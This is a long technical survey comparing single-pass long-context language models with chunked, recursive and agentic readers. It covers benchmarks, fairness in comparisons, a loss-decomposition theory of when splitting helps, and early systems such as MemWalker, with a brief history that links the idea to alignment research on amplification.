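# Gains of recursive and agentic readers over single-pass long-context models

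## Reading a long input in one pass or in many bounded calls

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens that a model can process in one request. One way to get an answer about a very long text is a single pass, which puts the whole text and the question into one call to the model. Another is to wrap the model in a program, called a harness, that cuts the text into chunks and divides the reading among many bounded calls, each given only part of the text.

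Systems that split a long input across many calls may build trees of summaries, use agents to search the text, or have a model write its own reading program. Their developers have often reported higher accuracy than with a single pass, sometimes by a wide margin. The size of the gain depends on the task and on the single-pass baseline the developers chose.

### One question, four ways of reading

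*Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the differences with a question about a 385,000-token transcript of *Critical Role*, a web series in which a group of people play Dungeons & Dragons. The task is to find the last spell that the character Vax'ildan casts in each episode.

A single pass puts the entire transcript in the prompt, and the model has to keep track of where episodes end, who is casting and which spell came last. The transcript also has to fit in the context window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports a window of 272,000 tokens for GPT-5, so a single pass would have to leave out nearly 30% of the transcript, making it a truncated baseline.

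In a fixed chunk pipeline, a programmer decides in advance where to split the input. Cao and colleagues built one for inputs too long for GPT-5. It splits the input into windows of 200,000 tokens, each overlapping the next by 50,000, gets an answer from each window, and merges the answers in a final call. This method can fail on the Vax'ildan question. The average episode in *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is 55,000 tokens, slightly longer than the overlap, so an episode can fall across a boundary so that no window contains all of it. The call that receives the first part may then return a spell that was not the last, and the merging call has no transcript to check it against.

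*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) arranges bounded calls in a tree. Its models, from the GPT-3 family, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of print. If a text was short enough, the model summarised it directly. Otherwise the program cut it into chunks, had the model summarise each one, joined the summaries and repeated the process until a single summary remained. A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so each call also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. The method works on books of any length. But the final summary of a long book has gone through several rounds of summarising, all done before anyone asks a question, and may well omit the detail needed to answer one, such as the last spell in the question about Vax'ildan.

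A navigating agent chooses what to read as it goes. The harness gives the model tools for searching the transcript and opening passages. The model might search for "Vax'ildan" near "cast", read around each hit, and search again with the names of the spells it has found. It reads only a small share of the text, which saves money, but it misses any spell whose wording its searches do not match. The opened passages also accumulate in the context window. When the window is full, many harnesses use compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier text and continues from the summary. Zhang and colleagues point out that this assumes some early details can safely be dropped.

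In the example from Cao and colleagues, the coding agent received the path of a text file, with no transcript in the prompt. It wrote a Python script that split the file by episode, kept the passages about Vax'ildan and extracted spell names by pattern matching. The first version missed many cases. The agent inspected the intermediate output, found references to spells that were specific to the show, and revised the script. Keeping the input in a file or variable and reaching it through code is called context offloading. A recursive language model, a design that Zhang and colleagues introduced, also lets the script call a model on any piece of the text, so a loop could extract the seven or so episodes and ask a model the question once for each. The call that writes the program is the root call, and the calls it launches are sub-calls.

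This question suits every form of divided reading because the answer for each episode depends only on that episode. If the question were whether Vax'ildan ever breaks a promise from an earlier episode, a reader would have to combine facts from distant chunks, a need called cross-chunk dependence.

### Origins in alignment research

Bounded reading interested alignment researchers well before context windows grew to a million tokens, because a person who supervises an AI system is a bounded reader too. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) described a person who can question a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had the machine too. In effect, the person consults a copy of themselves, who consults another copy, and so on. Christiano offered this process, HCH, as a precise way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment". In *A taxonomy of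 approaches to capability amplification*, the non-profit Ought gave each copy, or worker, 15 minutes and let it pass sub-questions to other workers. HCH is the limiting case in which the number of calls is unbounded. Ought's *Factored Cognition* (2018) gives the example of a worker asked why the protagonist of a novel crashed a car. The book is too large to include in the question, so the worker gets a pointer to it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification, and suggested that an expert given a hundred-page design document could look only at small parts as needed. Its experiments used toy algorithmic tasks with hand-coded decompositions, so they left open whether real questions can be divided this way. Wu and colleagues call their book summariser "directly inspired"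 by this work, and OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents it as a test of alignment techniques. The main attraction of their approach was that people could judge the summary of a section without reading the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting data on whole books would cost over 50 times as much per example. The summaries matched human ones for about 5% of books, but they could not be compared with summaries from a single pass because a whole book did not fit in the model's 2,048-token window.

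### Context rot

Models often don't make equally good use of everything in their context window, which is much of the reason to divide a long input even when it would fit. Accuracy tends to fall as the input gets longer, even well within the window, and researchers call this context rot. Bertsch and colleagues found that most models scored below 50% on their OOLONG benchmark at 128,000 tokens.

Length may not be the main reason accuracy falls on long inputs. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (November 2026) separates the effect of an input's length from that of its content. The experiments used a lookup task, varied the input from 512 to 32,000 tokens, and filled the same positions with either neutral text or statements in the same format as the evidence. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 32,000 tokens of neutral text did not reduce accuracy. A few sentences that contradicted the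 evidence eliminated most of the accuracy, and a single statement that gave the looked-up item a rival value multiplied the loss by 9 to 110.

A lookup task on a small model is weak evidence for a claim about the strongest models, but a test on a much larger model also supports the claim. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that padded puzzle prompts with other, unsolved puzzles. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% at about 99,000 tokens to 42.0% at about 790,000, a difference that was not statistically significant over ten runs per condition. The comparison starts at 99,000 tokens, so it cannot show losses that begin at shorter lengths. Together, the two experiments suggest that length hurts most when the input is full of items that compete with the relevant ones, as OOLONG inputs are throughout.

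Some of the measured drop also comes from models that never finish answering. With inputs of 256,000 tokens, only a quarter of its context window, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned nothing for 64% of the questions in OOLONG's synthetic half because its reasoning ran past the output limit.

### How the work grows with the input

Zhang and colleagues argue that the length a model can handle depends on the task, and they sort tasks by how the required work grows with the input. Finding one fact takes constant work, because only one sentence is relevant whether the text has 100 entries or 1,000. Labelling and counting every entry takes linear work, with one judgement per entry. Comparing every pair takes quadratic work, because a list of *n* entries contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 entries and 499,500 for 1,000. The linear and quadratic tasks are information-dense, meaning that they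 draw on most of the input.

Some questions about pairs can be answered without examining any pairs. To count the pairs of users who have both asked about a location, a program can find the users who qualify, say 30 out of 100, and compute 30 × 29 / 2 = 435. Zhang and colleagues prevented this shortcut in their pairwise benchmark by requiring a list of the pairs. If 300 of 1,000 users qualify, that list has 44,850 lines, and a single pass has to generate all of them token by token.

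A script can print the same list with a short double loop. Only labelling the entries needs a language model, and that work grows linearly with the number of entries, because the labels of each user's own entries determine whether a pair qualifies. Finding every two witness statements that contradict each other would be harder, since a model might have to judge each pair separately. The benchmark's "quadratic" results are therefore weaker evidence about such tasks than the name suggests.

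### The benchmarks

In S-NIAH (single needle in a haystack), a model must find one phrase or number hidden in a large amount of unrelated text. Zhang and colleagues use 50 of these tasks as their example of work that doesn't grow with the length of the input.

The synthetic half of OOLONG is built from text classification datasets. One of them consists of short questions of six types, such as those asking for a person, a place or a number. Each entry has a date and a user ID but no label, and the model has to infer the labels to determine which is most common, how a given user's entries differ, or what changed after a certain date. Inputs run from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. Bertsch and colleagues note that an iterative system could, in theory, call a model to label each entry and then add up the labels by a fixed rule. This makes the synthetic half nearly ideal for divided reading. Four models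 improved by only 0.79 to 10.9 points when the input included the correct labels, so the difficulty was mostly in finding the relevant entries and adding them up, and code can do the adding exactly.

OOLONG scores labels, dates and comparisons by exact match. A numeric answer earns 0.75 to the power of the error, so an error of one earns 0.75 and an error of ten earns about 0.06. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) criticises this rule for giving the same score to an answer of 1 when the truth is 10 and an answer of 991 when the truth is 1,000. The rule also affects comparisons across input lengths, because counts grow with the input. A reader that is always wrong by 1% scores 0.75 on a count of 100 and 0.06 on a count of 1,000. Some of the apparent context rot on OOLONG could come from this rule, which also favours any system that counts with code.

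The real half of OOLONG uses *Critical Role* transcripts, from one to 24 episodes at a time (55,000 to 1.3 million tokens), and takes its answers from fans' hand-compiled statistics on dice rolls and spells. The players digress, return to earlier events and sometimes revise them, so the text does not split cleanly into independent entries. Bertsch and colleagues tried a simple agent that let GPT-5 search the transcript and run code for up to five steps. It scored 16 points below GPT-5's single pass on one episode and nearly 18 points below on two episodes.

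Zhang and colleagues made the pairwise benchmark OOLONG-Pairs from the six-type question dataset. Each of its 20 questions requires the system to list every pair of users whose entries meet some condition. The score is F1, which combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that are listed.

Answering a BrowseComp-Plus question requires combining information from several web documents in a fixed collection of 100,000. Zhang and colleagues gave each system 1,000 documents per question (6 to 11 million tokens), always including the necessary ones, while Cao and colleagues used the full collection of 750 million tokens. Scores from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

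LongBench-v2 is a multiple-choice test with six categories, including questions about single documents, long dialogues and code repositories. Zhang and colleagues use only the code category, CodeQA, with inputs from 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens.

### What a fair comparison needs

A reported gain over a single pass is evidence for splitting the input across many calls only to the extent that both methods use the same model and answer format at comparable cost, the input fits in the single-pass baseline's context window, and the comparison includes enough samples. Few studies meet all five conditions.

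If a comparison uses different models for the two systems, the result mixes the effects of the harness and the model. Zhang and colleagues compare a recursive system built on GPT-5 with the coding agent Claude Code, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1. The recursive system also uses the smaller GPT-5-mini for its sub-calls, which if anything puts it at a disadvantage.

The second condition fails most clearly on the largest inputs. Zhang and colleagues report a score of zero, marked with an asterisk, for GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus because the input runs to millions of tokens and the model's window holds only 272,000. The score therefore doesn't measure how well GPT-5 reads. Cao and colleagues instead gave GPT-5 a random 100,000 tokens of the collection, about one part in 7,500. It answered 20% of the questions correctly, which they think is likely because it had seen the material in training. On OOLONG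 and LongBench-v2, the "full context" baseline of Cao and colleagues uses the sliding-window pipeline for any input above 200,000 tokens, so for those inputs the comparison is between two methods that both read the input in parts.

Answer format includes whether the model answers at all, since a missing answer usually counts as wrong. At 256,000 tokens, Bertsch and colleagues found that GPT-5 attempted 83% of the synthetic OOLONG questions and got 44.5% of those right, while the newer GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right. If refusals count as errors, GPT-5 scores about 37% and GPT-5.2 about 17%. A harness that keeps prompting until it gets an answer would recover many of the points lost to refusals without reading the input any better. A fair test gives the single-pass model the same instruction to answer and enough output tokens to do so.

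Cost matters because extra computing can improve accuracy in other ways. On OOLONG, a single pass with GPT-5 cost Zhang and colleagues $0.14 on average and a recursive run cost $0.43, so for about the same money they could run three single passes and take the most common answer. Across their benchmarks, however, the median recursive run was cheaper than the median single pass, and the mean was raised by a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer.

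By chance alone, a system that is right half the time will score between about 36% and 64% in 19 out of 20 tests of 50 independent questions. With 200 questions, the range narrows to about 43% to 57%. These ranges hold only if the questions are independent, and OOLONG's are not. Each synthetic input is used for 25 questions, so 50 questions on one dataset at one length come from only two inputs, and a single odd input can affect half the score. Running both systems on the same questions makes a comparison more reliable, and Cao and colleagues reran every baseline on the 200 questions they had sampled from each benchmark.

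## Theory of when splitting the input should win

Giving each call a short piece of text avoids the errors that come with long prompts, but the call can't see what is in the other pieces. A framework from June 2025, which its developers later revised, weighs these two effects against each other. It covers the simplest split system, in which a program cuts the input into equal chunks, a worker call reads each chunk, and a manager call combines the workers' outputs.

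### Three sources of loss

The framework rates a reader by its fidelity, a number from 0 to 1. For questions with one right answer, fidelity is roughly the probability of answering correctly. The fidelity *S* of a split system is the product of three factors:

*S* = *Q* × *A* × *M*

The task fidelity *Q* is what the system would achieve if its workers and manager made no mistakes and were limited only by each worker seeing just its own chunk. Suppose the last chapter of a novel identifies the thief only as the owner of a green umbrella, and the first chapter mentions in passing who owns one. A worker given only the first chapter has no reason to report the umbrella, even if it reads the chapter accurately. The aggregator fidelity *A* is the fraction of *Q* that remains when a real manager replaces the flawless one. The model fidelity *M* is the fraction of that result that remains when real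 workers, which sometimes misread their chunks, also replace the flawless ones.

With factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the system is right about 68% of the time. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−ln *S* = (−ln *Q*) + (−ln *A*) + (−ln *M*)

Each term on the right is a log loss, which is zero for a perfect component and grows without limit as fidelity approaches zero. In this example the losses are 0.11, 0.05 and 0.22, which add up to 0.38. A single pass has no chunk boundaries and no manager, so all of its loss is model loss, but the model has to read the whole input at once.

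Under these definitions, the equation holds for any split system because each factor is the ratio between one stage and the next. Using it to make predictions requires further assumptions about how the losses grow with input length.

### Proposition 3.1 and its proof

The framework's main result, Proposition 3.1, is that beyond some input length, the split system has a lower loss than a single pass, given two assumptions. The first is that *L*(*T*), the log loss of a single pass over *T* tokens, grows faster than linearly, so that the loss per token, *L*(*T*)/*T*, eventually exceeds any fixed number. The second is that the split system's loss per chunk, counting all three sources, never exceeds some constant *b*, however many chunks there are.

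If the chunk length is fixed at *c* tokens, an input of *T* tokens splits into *T*/*c* chunks. By the second assumption, the total split loss is at most *bT*/*c*. By the first assumption, the single pass's loss per token, *L*(*T*)/*T*, rises above *b*/*c* at some length and stays there. From that length on, *L*(*T*) is greater than *bT*/*c*, and so greater than the split loss.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let the single-pass loss be 0.01*T*² and the split loss 0.1 + 0.02*T*, where *T* is the input length in units of 10,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens the single pass has the lower loss, 0.04 against 0.14. The losses are equal when *T*² − 2*T* − 10 = 0, which gives *T* = 1 + √11, or about 43,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens the single pass has a loss of 4.0 and is right about 2% of the time, while the split system has a loss of 0.5 and is right 61% of the time.

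If the answer depends more heavily on combining facts from different chunks, the fixed part of the split loss rises, say from 0.1 to 1.0. The crossing then moves to *T* = 1 + √101, or about 110,000 tokens. The same model reads each chunk just as well as before, but the input has to be two and a half times as long before splitting gives the lower loss.

### What the workers have to report

The framework has three regimes. When neither the task loss nor the single-pass model loss is large, splitting changes little. When the model loss dominates, splitting helps, and medium-sized chunks usually work best because very short ones break more connections in the text and give the manager more outputs to merge. When the task loss dominates, the single pass does better unless the manager gets most of the original text back.

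A task's loss also depends on what the workers are told to return. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and one chunk contains 3, 5 and 90 while another contains 8, 12 and 40. The answer is 5. If each worker answers the original question for its chunk, the manager receives 5 and 12 and cannot tell that 5 is right. If each worker returns its smallest number, the manager receives 3 and 8, and the 5 is lost. If each returns its two smallest, the manager receives 3, 5, 8 and 12 and can find the answer, and this works for a list of any length.

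The framework's developers used a model, the planner, to turn the original prompt into such instructions, with one prompt for the workers and one for the manager. On the second-smallest task, it correctly asked each worker for two numbers. The developers then showed the planner its failures on a separate validation set and let it revise the prompts once. The planner's prompts scored visibly better than simple handwritten ones on number finding and on multiple-choice questions from LongBench-v2. A fair single-pass baseline would need a similar round of prompt revision.

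With the same method, other questions about the list require workers to return many more numbers. Finding the hundredth-smallest number may require each worker to return a hundred numbers, and finding the median of a list in unknown order may require the workers to return a large part of the list.

### The test on six tasks

The developers tested the framework on six tasks with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, using five models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 72B. They varied the split system's chunk size from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The scores below are for inputs of 128,000 tokens, and the split columns give the lowest and highest scores across chunk sizes. Scores are F1 (word overlap with the correct answer) for open questions, ROUGE (overlap with a reference summary) for summaries, and accuracy for the other rows.

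| Task | GPT-4o mini, single pass | GPT-4o mini, split | Llama 70B, single pass | Llama 70B, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value retrieval | 0.60 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.15 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Number finding | 0.11 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.09 | 0.39–0.57 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.56 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.33–0.48 | 0.23 | 0.15–0.46 |
| Summarisation | 0.13 | 0.08–0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16–0.28 |
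| Masked speaker | 0.19 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04–0.17 |

On number finding, splitting helped both models in the table at every chunk size. Llama 70B with 16,000-token chunks scored 0.57, while the stronger GPT-4o scored 0.33 in a single pass. On open questions, multiple-choice questions and summaries, splitting beat the single pass with a well-chosen chunk size but could score lower with a poor one. Some of the multiple-choice scores should be read with caution. Llama's 0.15 with the smallest chunks is below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the system often gave no valid answer.

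Splitting failed on the masked-speaker task, in which the model reads a script with one character's name hidden and has to identify that character. Llama's score rose from 0.04 with 1,000-token chunks to 0.17 with 64,000-token chunks, as one would expect if the clues were spread through the script. But a single pass scored only 0.18, so the results show that splitting can remove what little ability a model has, but they don't show that these models could do the task when given the whole script.

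Key-value retrieval, in which a model looks up the value stored under a given key, belongs with the tasks on which splitting helps. It has almost no task loss, and weaker models had a large model loss at this length. Splitting raised Llama 70B's accuracy from 0.15 to at least 0.91, the largest gain in the experiment. The developers describe retrieval as a case where splitting makes little difference, which is true of the choice of chunk size and of GPT-4o, whose single pass was already perfect at every length.

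Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens did little to recover the information lost by splitting. With 16,000-token chunks, Llama's score on open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54, and its masked-speaker score stayed at 0.07. An overlap can preserve a sentence or scene that a boundary would cut in half, but it can't put clues 50,000 tokens apart in the same chunk.

The framework was more useful for choosing a chunk size. For three models on open questions and summarisation, the developers tried each size on a few random documents, picked the best, and compared its score with the best score from a full search. Three documents per size matched the full search in only one of the six cases, five matched it in four, and ten in five. With ten documents, the only miss was GPT-4o mini on summarisation, which scored 0.14 instead of 0.15. The developers already knew that splitting helped on both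 tasks, so the experiment did not test whether a few documents can show if a new task should be split at all.

*ChunkRank* (2026) isolates the task loss almost completely, using a newer model. It compares one call to Claude Haiku 4.5 with a chunked system that takes the first non-empty answer from any chunk. On two sets of questions that need a single fact, the methods scored about the same, with 35.0 and 57.0 for the single call and 36.0 and 59.0 for the chunked system. On 136 questions that need facts from more than one place, the single call won by 55.1 to 34.6. The documents in this last set averaged only about 1,300 tokens, too short for context rot to hurt the single call, and the test deliberately split them into 256-token chunks. Because the chunked system takes the first answer, it cannot combine partial evidence, so a better manager might have recovered some of the 20 points.

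### How safe are the assumptions?

Proposition 3.1 depends almost entirely on the assumption that single-pass loss grows faster than linearly with input length. Suppose that reading *L* tokens produces a loss of *L*^α. Then *n* chunks of *T*/*n* tokens have a combined loss of *n*(*T*/*n*)^α, which equals *n*^(1−α) × *T*^α. If α is 2, splitting the input into ten chunks reduces the model loss to a tenth. If α is 1, splitting doesn't reduce the model loss, and the system still incurs the task and aggregator losses.

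The developers defend the assumption partly by ruling out linear growth. They reason that splitting would not improve key-value retrieval if growth were linear, and it clearly does. This argument is circular because the proposition is meant to explain the benefit of splitting. It also assumes that every worker's errors add to the total, but in retrieval only one chunk holds the answer, and the workers reading the other chunks need only report that they found nothing.

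Their accuracy figures allow a more direct check. From 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, the log loss on number finding grew by a factor of 2.2 for GPT-4o mini and 2.6 for Llama 70B, slightly more than the factor of 2 that linear growth would give. For GPT-4o, the strongest of the three, it grew by a factor of 1.8. Growth was far slower at shorter lengths, where GPT-4o mini's loss only doubled from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. One explanation is that each question has a fixed difficulty plus a part that rises steeply near the end of the context window. That pattern would favour splitting inputs near the limit and give little reason to split much shorter ones.

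Newer models may have a flatter curve. GPT-5.5's small drop on padded puzzles, in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, corresponds to a 6% increase in log loss for an eightfold increase in length. Most of that input was irrelevant padding, so the result is weak evidence about information-dense tasks. On some benchmarks the assumption eventually fails for every model, because a reader that guesses among four options has a log loss of about 1.4, and longer text can't push it much higher.

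The bound on the loss per chunk can fail too, because the task loss may grow with the square of the number of chunks if a question requires comparing every chunk with every other. The manager also has to read all the workers' outputs, so its input gets longer with every added chunk. If models lose accuracy faster than linearly as their input grows, the manager will too. Ordinary code can merge the outputs without this problem when they are numbers or labels. Otherwise the system needs several layers of managers. An additive version of the proof avoids the difficulty by assuming bounded task and aggregator losses only up to a maximum number of chunks, but then the chunks have to grow with the input. The split system's model loss therefore grows at the same rate as the single pass's, and its advantage is at most a constant factor.

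Even when both assumptions hold, the proposition implies only that splitting loses less accuracy than a single pass, and the split system can still be wrong most of the time. In the second invented example, the two systems are equally accurate at 110,000 tokens, but each is right only about 30% of the time. In the first example, which seemed to favor splitting strongly, the split system would be right only 12% of the time at a million tokens.

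The framework also lacks an independent way to measure cross-chunk dependence. The developers estimate task loss from the difference between the split system's outputs and those of a single pass, summed over different numbers of chunks. A large difference could mean that splitting lost the correct answer or that it found one the single pass missed, as it did for Llama on key-value retrieval. Getting the estimate also requires running both systems, which already shows which one is better. Predicting the winner would require a measure based only on the question and the text.

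### Counting the messages between workers

In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) prove how much *w* workers must communicate to solve some simple tasks when an input of *N* items is divided equally among them. They assume an idealised transformer that makes no reading errors, so their results cover time and communication but not context rot.

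Looking up a value takes a constant amount of communication, because the one worker that holds the key can send the answer to the manager. State tracking, in which each item changes the current state, takes messages in proportion to the number of workers. For example, to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, each worker reduces its part to "even" or "odd", and pairs of workers then merge their results. With a million digits and a thousand workers, the longest chain of steps is about a thousand for reading plus ten for merging, instead of a million for a single reader. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that a single agent can imitate any such group with the same total work, up to a constant factor, so splitting the input reduces the total work by at most that factor.

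Splitting the input helps least on multi-hop questions. To answer "Who is the friend of George's boss?", the workers must first find George's boss, and only then can the worker that holds the next fact search for the right name. Each extra hop can require another round of messages, and in the worst case adding workers doesn't reduce the number of rounds. If the workers report only once, the system will fail on such a question unless they return nearly all of their facts. This explains the result in *ChunkRank*, and the explanation doesn't depend on document length.

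Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these protocols with Llama models against a vote among several single passes. In a search for one hidden fact, splitting kept accuracy steady as the input grew, while the vote became less accurate. Merging in pairs was the best method on even-or-odd strings. On multi-hop questions, repeated rounds of queries generally beat the vote, but the vote sometimes did better with four hops, the fewest tested. They suggest this is probably because each round adds another chance of failure, which at four hops outweighed the benefit of searching a smaller set of facts. They also warn that systems with a single manager only move the context bottleneck to that manager, and again suggest merging results in stages.

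Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that, on the even-or-odd task, if the length of each voter's reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the number of voters has to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length. This result applies to voters that reason briefly, since a voter allowed to reason at length could track the digits one by one.

### An accuracy guarantee for recursive splitting

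Later work extends the analysis from one layer of workers to recursion. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaces the code that a recursive language model writes for itself with a fixed program. The program cuts a text into *k* pieces, cuts each of those again until the pieces are short enough, calls the model once on each final piece, and merges the results by a fixed rule. With *d* levels of cutting, this takes *k*^*d* calls, plus one to identify the type of task. The program is therefore certain to stop, and a user can calculate a limit on its compute in advance, neither of which is guaranteed when the model writes its own loop.

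Their accuracy theorem is less secure. Roy and colleagues assume that a direct call has an accuracy of *A*₀ × ρ^(*n*/*K*), where *A*₀ is the accuracy on very short inputs, *n* is the input length, *K* is the context window and ρ is a number below 1. The logarithm of this expression falls linearly with *n*, so the loss grows linearly, and Proposition 3.1 does not apply to linear loss. Under this model, splitting lowers accuracy if every piece has to be read correctly, because the losses due to length add up to the same total and each extra call contributes another factor of *A*₀. With *A*₀ at 0.99 and 100 pieces, those extra factors cut accuracy to 37% of the direct call's.

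Roy and colleagues conclude that worst-case accuracy falls only as a power of the input length, much more slowly than the exponential fall of a direct call, but their own bound does not support this. It raises the accuracy of a single call to the power of the number of pieces, which grows in proportion to the input, so the bound falls exponentially. The power law follows only if the exponent is the number of levels of cutting. With two-way cuts, ten levels produce 1,024 pieces. If each call is right 99% of the time, an exponent of 10 gives about 90%, and an exponent of 1,024 gives about 0.003%.

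The low figure is a guaranteed minimum, and results on many tasks will be far better, because a count can be almost right despite a few wrong labels and a lookup depends on only one piece. The strongest guarantee in the literature on splitting comes from Roy and colleagues, who show that accuracy per question stays constant however long the input is, provided the task breaks into independent questions, each answered from a single piece and merged without error.

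### What recursive calls can compute

Recursion also has a formal advantage that does not depend on reading errors. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a model that can pause, pass a subproblem to a fresh copy of itself, and continue with only the answer. They ask which problems such a model can solve if no single context may exceed length *S*.

A model that writes all its reasoning into one context runs out of room after about *S* steps. If it can summarise and discard earlier reasoning, it can solve any problem that a conventional computer can solve with memory proportional to *S*, however long the computation takes. Recursion to a fixed depth gives it the same power. With unlimited depth, it can solve any problem solvable in time exponential in *S*, a class that most computer scientists believe is strictly larger. Yang and colleagues also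 prove that a more elaborate controller cannot do better under the same limits on memory and depth.

These theorems are about long reasoning and reveal little about long inputs, because they require *S* to be at least as large as the input, so that the whole problem fits into one context. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion does not shorten the text a call has to read, and that the hard part of a needle-in-a-haystack search is getting to the right passage. The power of unlimited recursion may also require an exponential number of levels. The theorems do not rule out that the recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues, whose sub-calls are usually plain model calls, can do more than a system that summarises. The equivalence counts everything a controller stores against the limit *S*, while a REPL can hold an input many times longer than the model's context window.

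To test the theory, Yang and colleagues trained small, equally sized models to reproduce the searches of a program that solves Go positions on a four-by-four board. On positions like those in training, the recursive model reproduced 91.8% of the searches in full, compared with 73.4% for a model that wrote everything into one sequence and 71.0% for one that erased and summarised. On searches longer than any in training, the recursive model reproduced 38.5%, the single-sequence model 1.0% and the summarising model 5.6%. All three models named the right winner more than 96% of the time on positions like those in training.

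*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, addresses the much wider gap on longer searches. It proves that a transformer that sees the full sequence can work out which part belongs to the current subproblem and ignore the rest, using a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. Isolating the subproblems should therefore bring little benefit on problems like those in training once there is enough data, because the standard limit on the error changes only by a constant factor.

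A model trained on full sequences may learn a rule that fails on unfamiliar problems. When it works through an expression such as add(square(double(2)), 1), each inner result stays in the sequence. If an inner result happens to equal the final answer throughout the training data, copying it is a simpler rule than doing the arithmetic, but it fails on any problem where the two differ. A recursive model can't learn to copy from the inner working because its input never includes it. Yang and colleagues prove that a model trained on full sequences can be perfect on new examples of the same kind and still fail when given one of the subproblems alone. A harness that gives isolated pieces of text to an ordinary model, trained mostly on whole documents and conversations, risks the same failure.

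## The first reading agents and their reported gains, 2023 to 2024

When the reading agents of 2023 and 2024 were built, a single short story could be too long for a prompt. MemWalker (October 2023) ran on a model with a 4,096-token window, and ReadAgent (February 2024) ran mainly on one with an 8,000-token window. Chain of Agents (June 2024) used six models with windows from 8,000 to 200,000 tokens. Some current models accept a million tokens, enough for nearly every text in these studies. The old results therefore matter today mainly where the whole input fit in the single-pass baseline's window, which was true of only some of the comparisons.

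### MemWalker's tree of summaries

*Walking Down the Memory Maze* (Chen, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2023) introduced MemWalker, which builds a tree of summaries, much as Wu and colleagues did for books, and then follows the tree back to the original text. The lowest summaries each cover a segment of 1,000 or 1,200 tokens, and each higher summary condenses up to eight neighbouring ones from the level below, ending in a single root. Building the tree doesn't require a question, so the same tree can be used for many questions.

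To answer a question, the model starts at the root and reads the summaries one level below. It writes a short justification, then picks the most promising summary. At the bottom of the tree, it reads the original segment and either answers or goes back up to try another branch. In one example, the question is why a young Martian called Ro changed his mind about his people being backward. The model opens a segment in which Ro carries stones to throw at his enemies, finds no answer, goes back up and finds it in the next segment. Throughout the search, the prompt includes text from the nodes the model has already visited, which Chen and colleagues call working memory.

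The MemWalker tests used Stable Beluga 2, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They included 187 multiple-choice questions about stories (QuALITY), 306 questions about TV and film scripts (SummScreenFD) and 101 about US government reports (GovReport). For the scripts and reports, Stable Beluga 2 wrote "who" questions from existing summaries, and a person checked the answers. The first number in each table cell is the accuracy on all texts, and the second is the accuracy on long texts only, meaning those above 8,000 tokens for stories, 6,000 for scripts and 12,000 for reports.

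| Method | QuALITY | SummScreenFD | GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, start of text | 56.7 / 64.8 | 62.7 / 62.7 | 59.4 / 56.3 |
| Single pass, end of text | 70.1 / 72.5 | 64.7 / 63.1 | 50.5 / 50.0 |
| Retrieval of relevant segments | 63.1 / 64.8 | 63.7 / 62.2 | 54.0 / 52.1 |
| Running summary | 51.3 / 56.0 | 47.7 / 45.4 | 35.6 / 33.8 |
| MemWalker | 67.4 / 73.6 | 67.3 / 64.5 | 59.4 / 60.4 |

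On long texts, MemWalker beat the better of the two truncated baselines by 1.1, 1.4 and 4.1 points. Even if every question in each dataset had been about a long text, those margins would be about two, four and four questions. This comparison is a little harsh on MemWalker, because nobody could know in advance which end of the text to keep. Still, a model that saw less than half of each long story did almost as well as MemWalker, which could read any part of it.

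No baseline using the same model as MemWalker could fit the long texts in its context window. The closest comparison with reading the whole input is on the shorter half of each dataset, where truncation removed the least, and MemWalker had no advantage there. Chen and colleagues also tried two models with longer windows, MPT (8,000 tokens) and LongChat (16,000 tokens). MemWalker beat both by about 25 points on long stories, but those models have only 13 billion parameters, so the result mostly compares a large model with small ones. On long scripts, MPT came within a point of MemWalker.

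Without working memory, MemWalker's accuracy fell by 5 to 13 points. Even the smallest drop would put it below the better truncated baseline on all three full datasets. Asking Stable Beluga 2 to justify each move beforehand raised its accuracy by 0.6 to 6.9 points, but the same request hurt weaker models. On QuALITY, it lowered the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat from 48.1% to 39.6%.

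The model turned back at least once on 15% to 19% of questions and answered 60% to 79% of those correctly. This was about the same as its overall accuracy, except on government reports, where accuracy after turning back was much higher. These figures cover only the wrong turns that the model reversed, so they leave out searches in which it took a wrong branch and answered confidently from the wrong segment.

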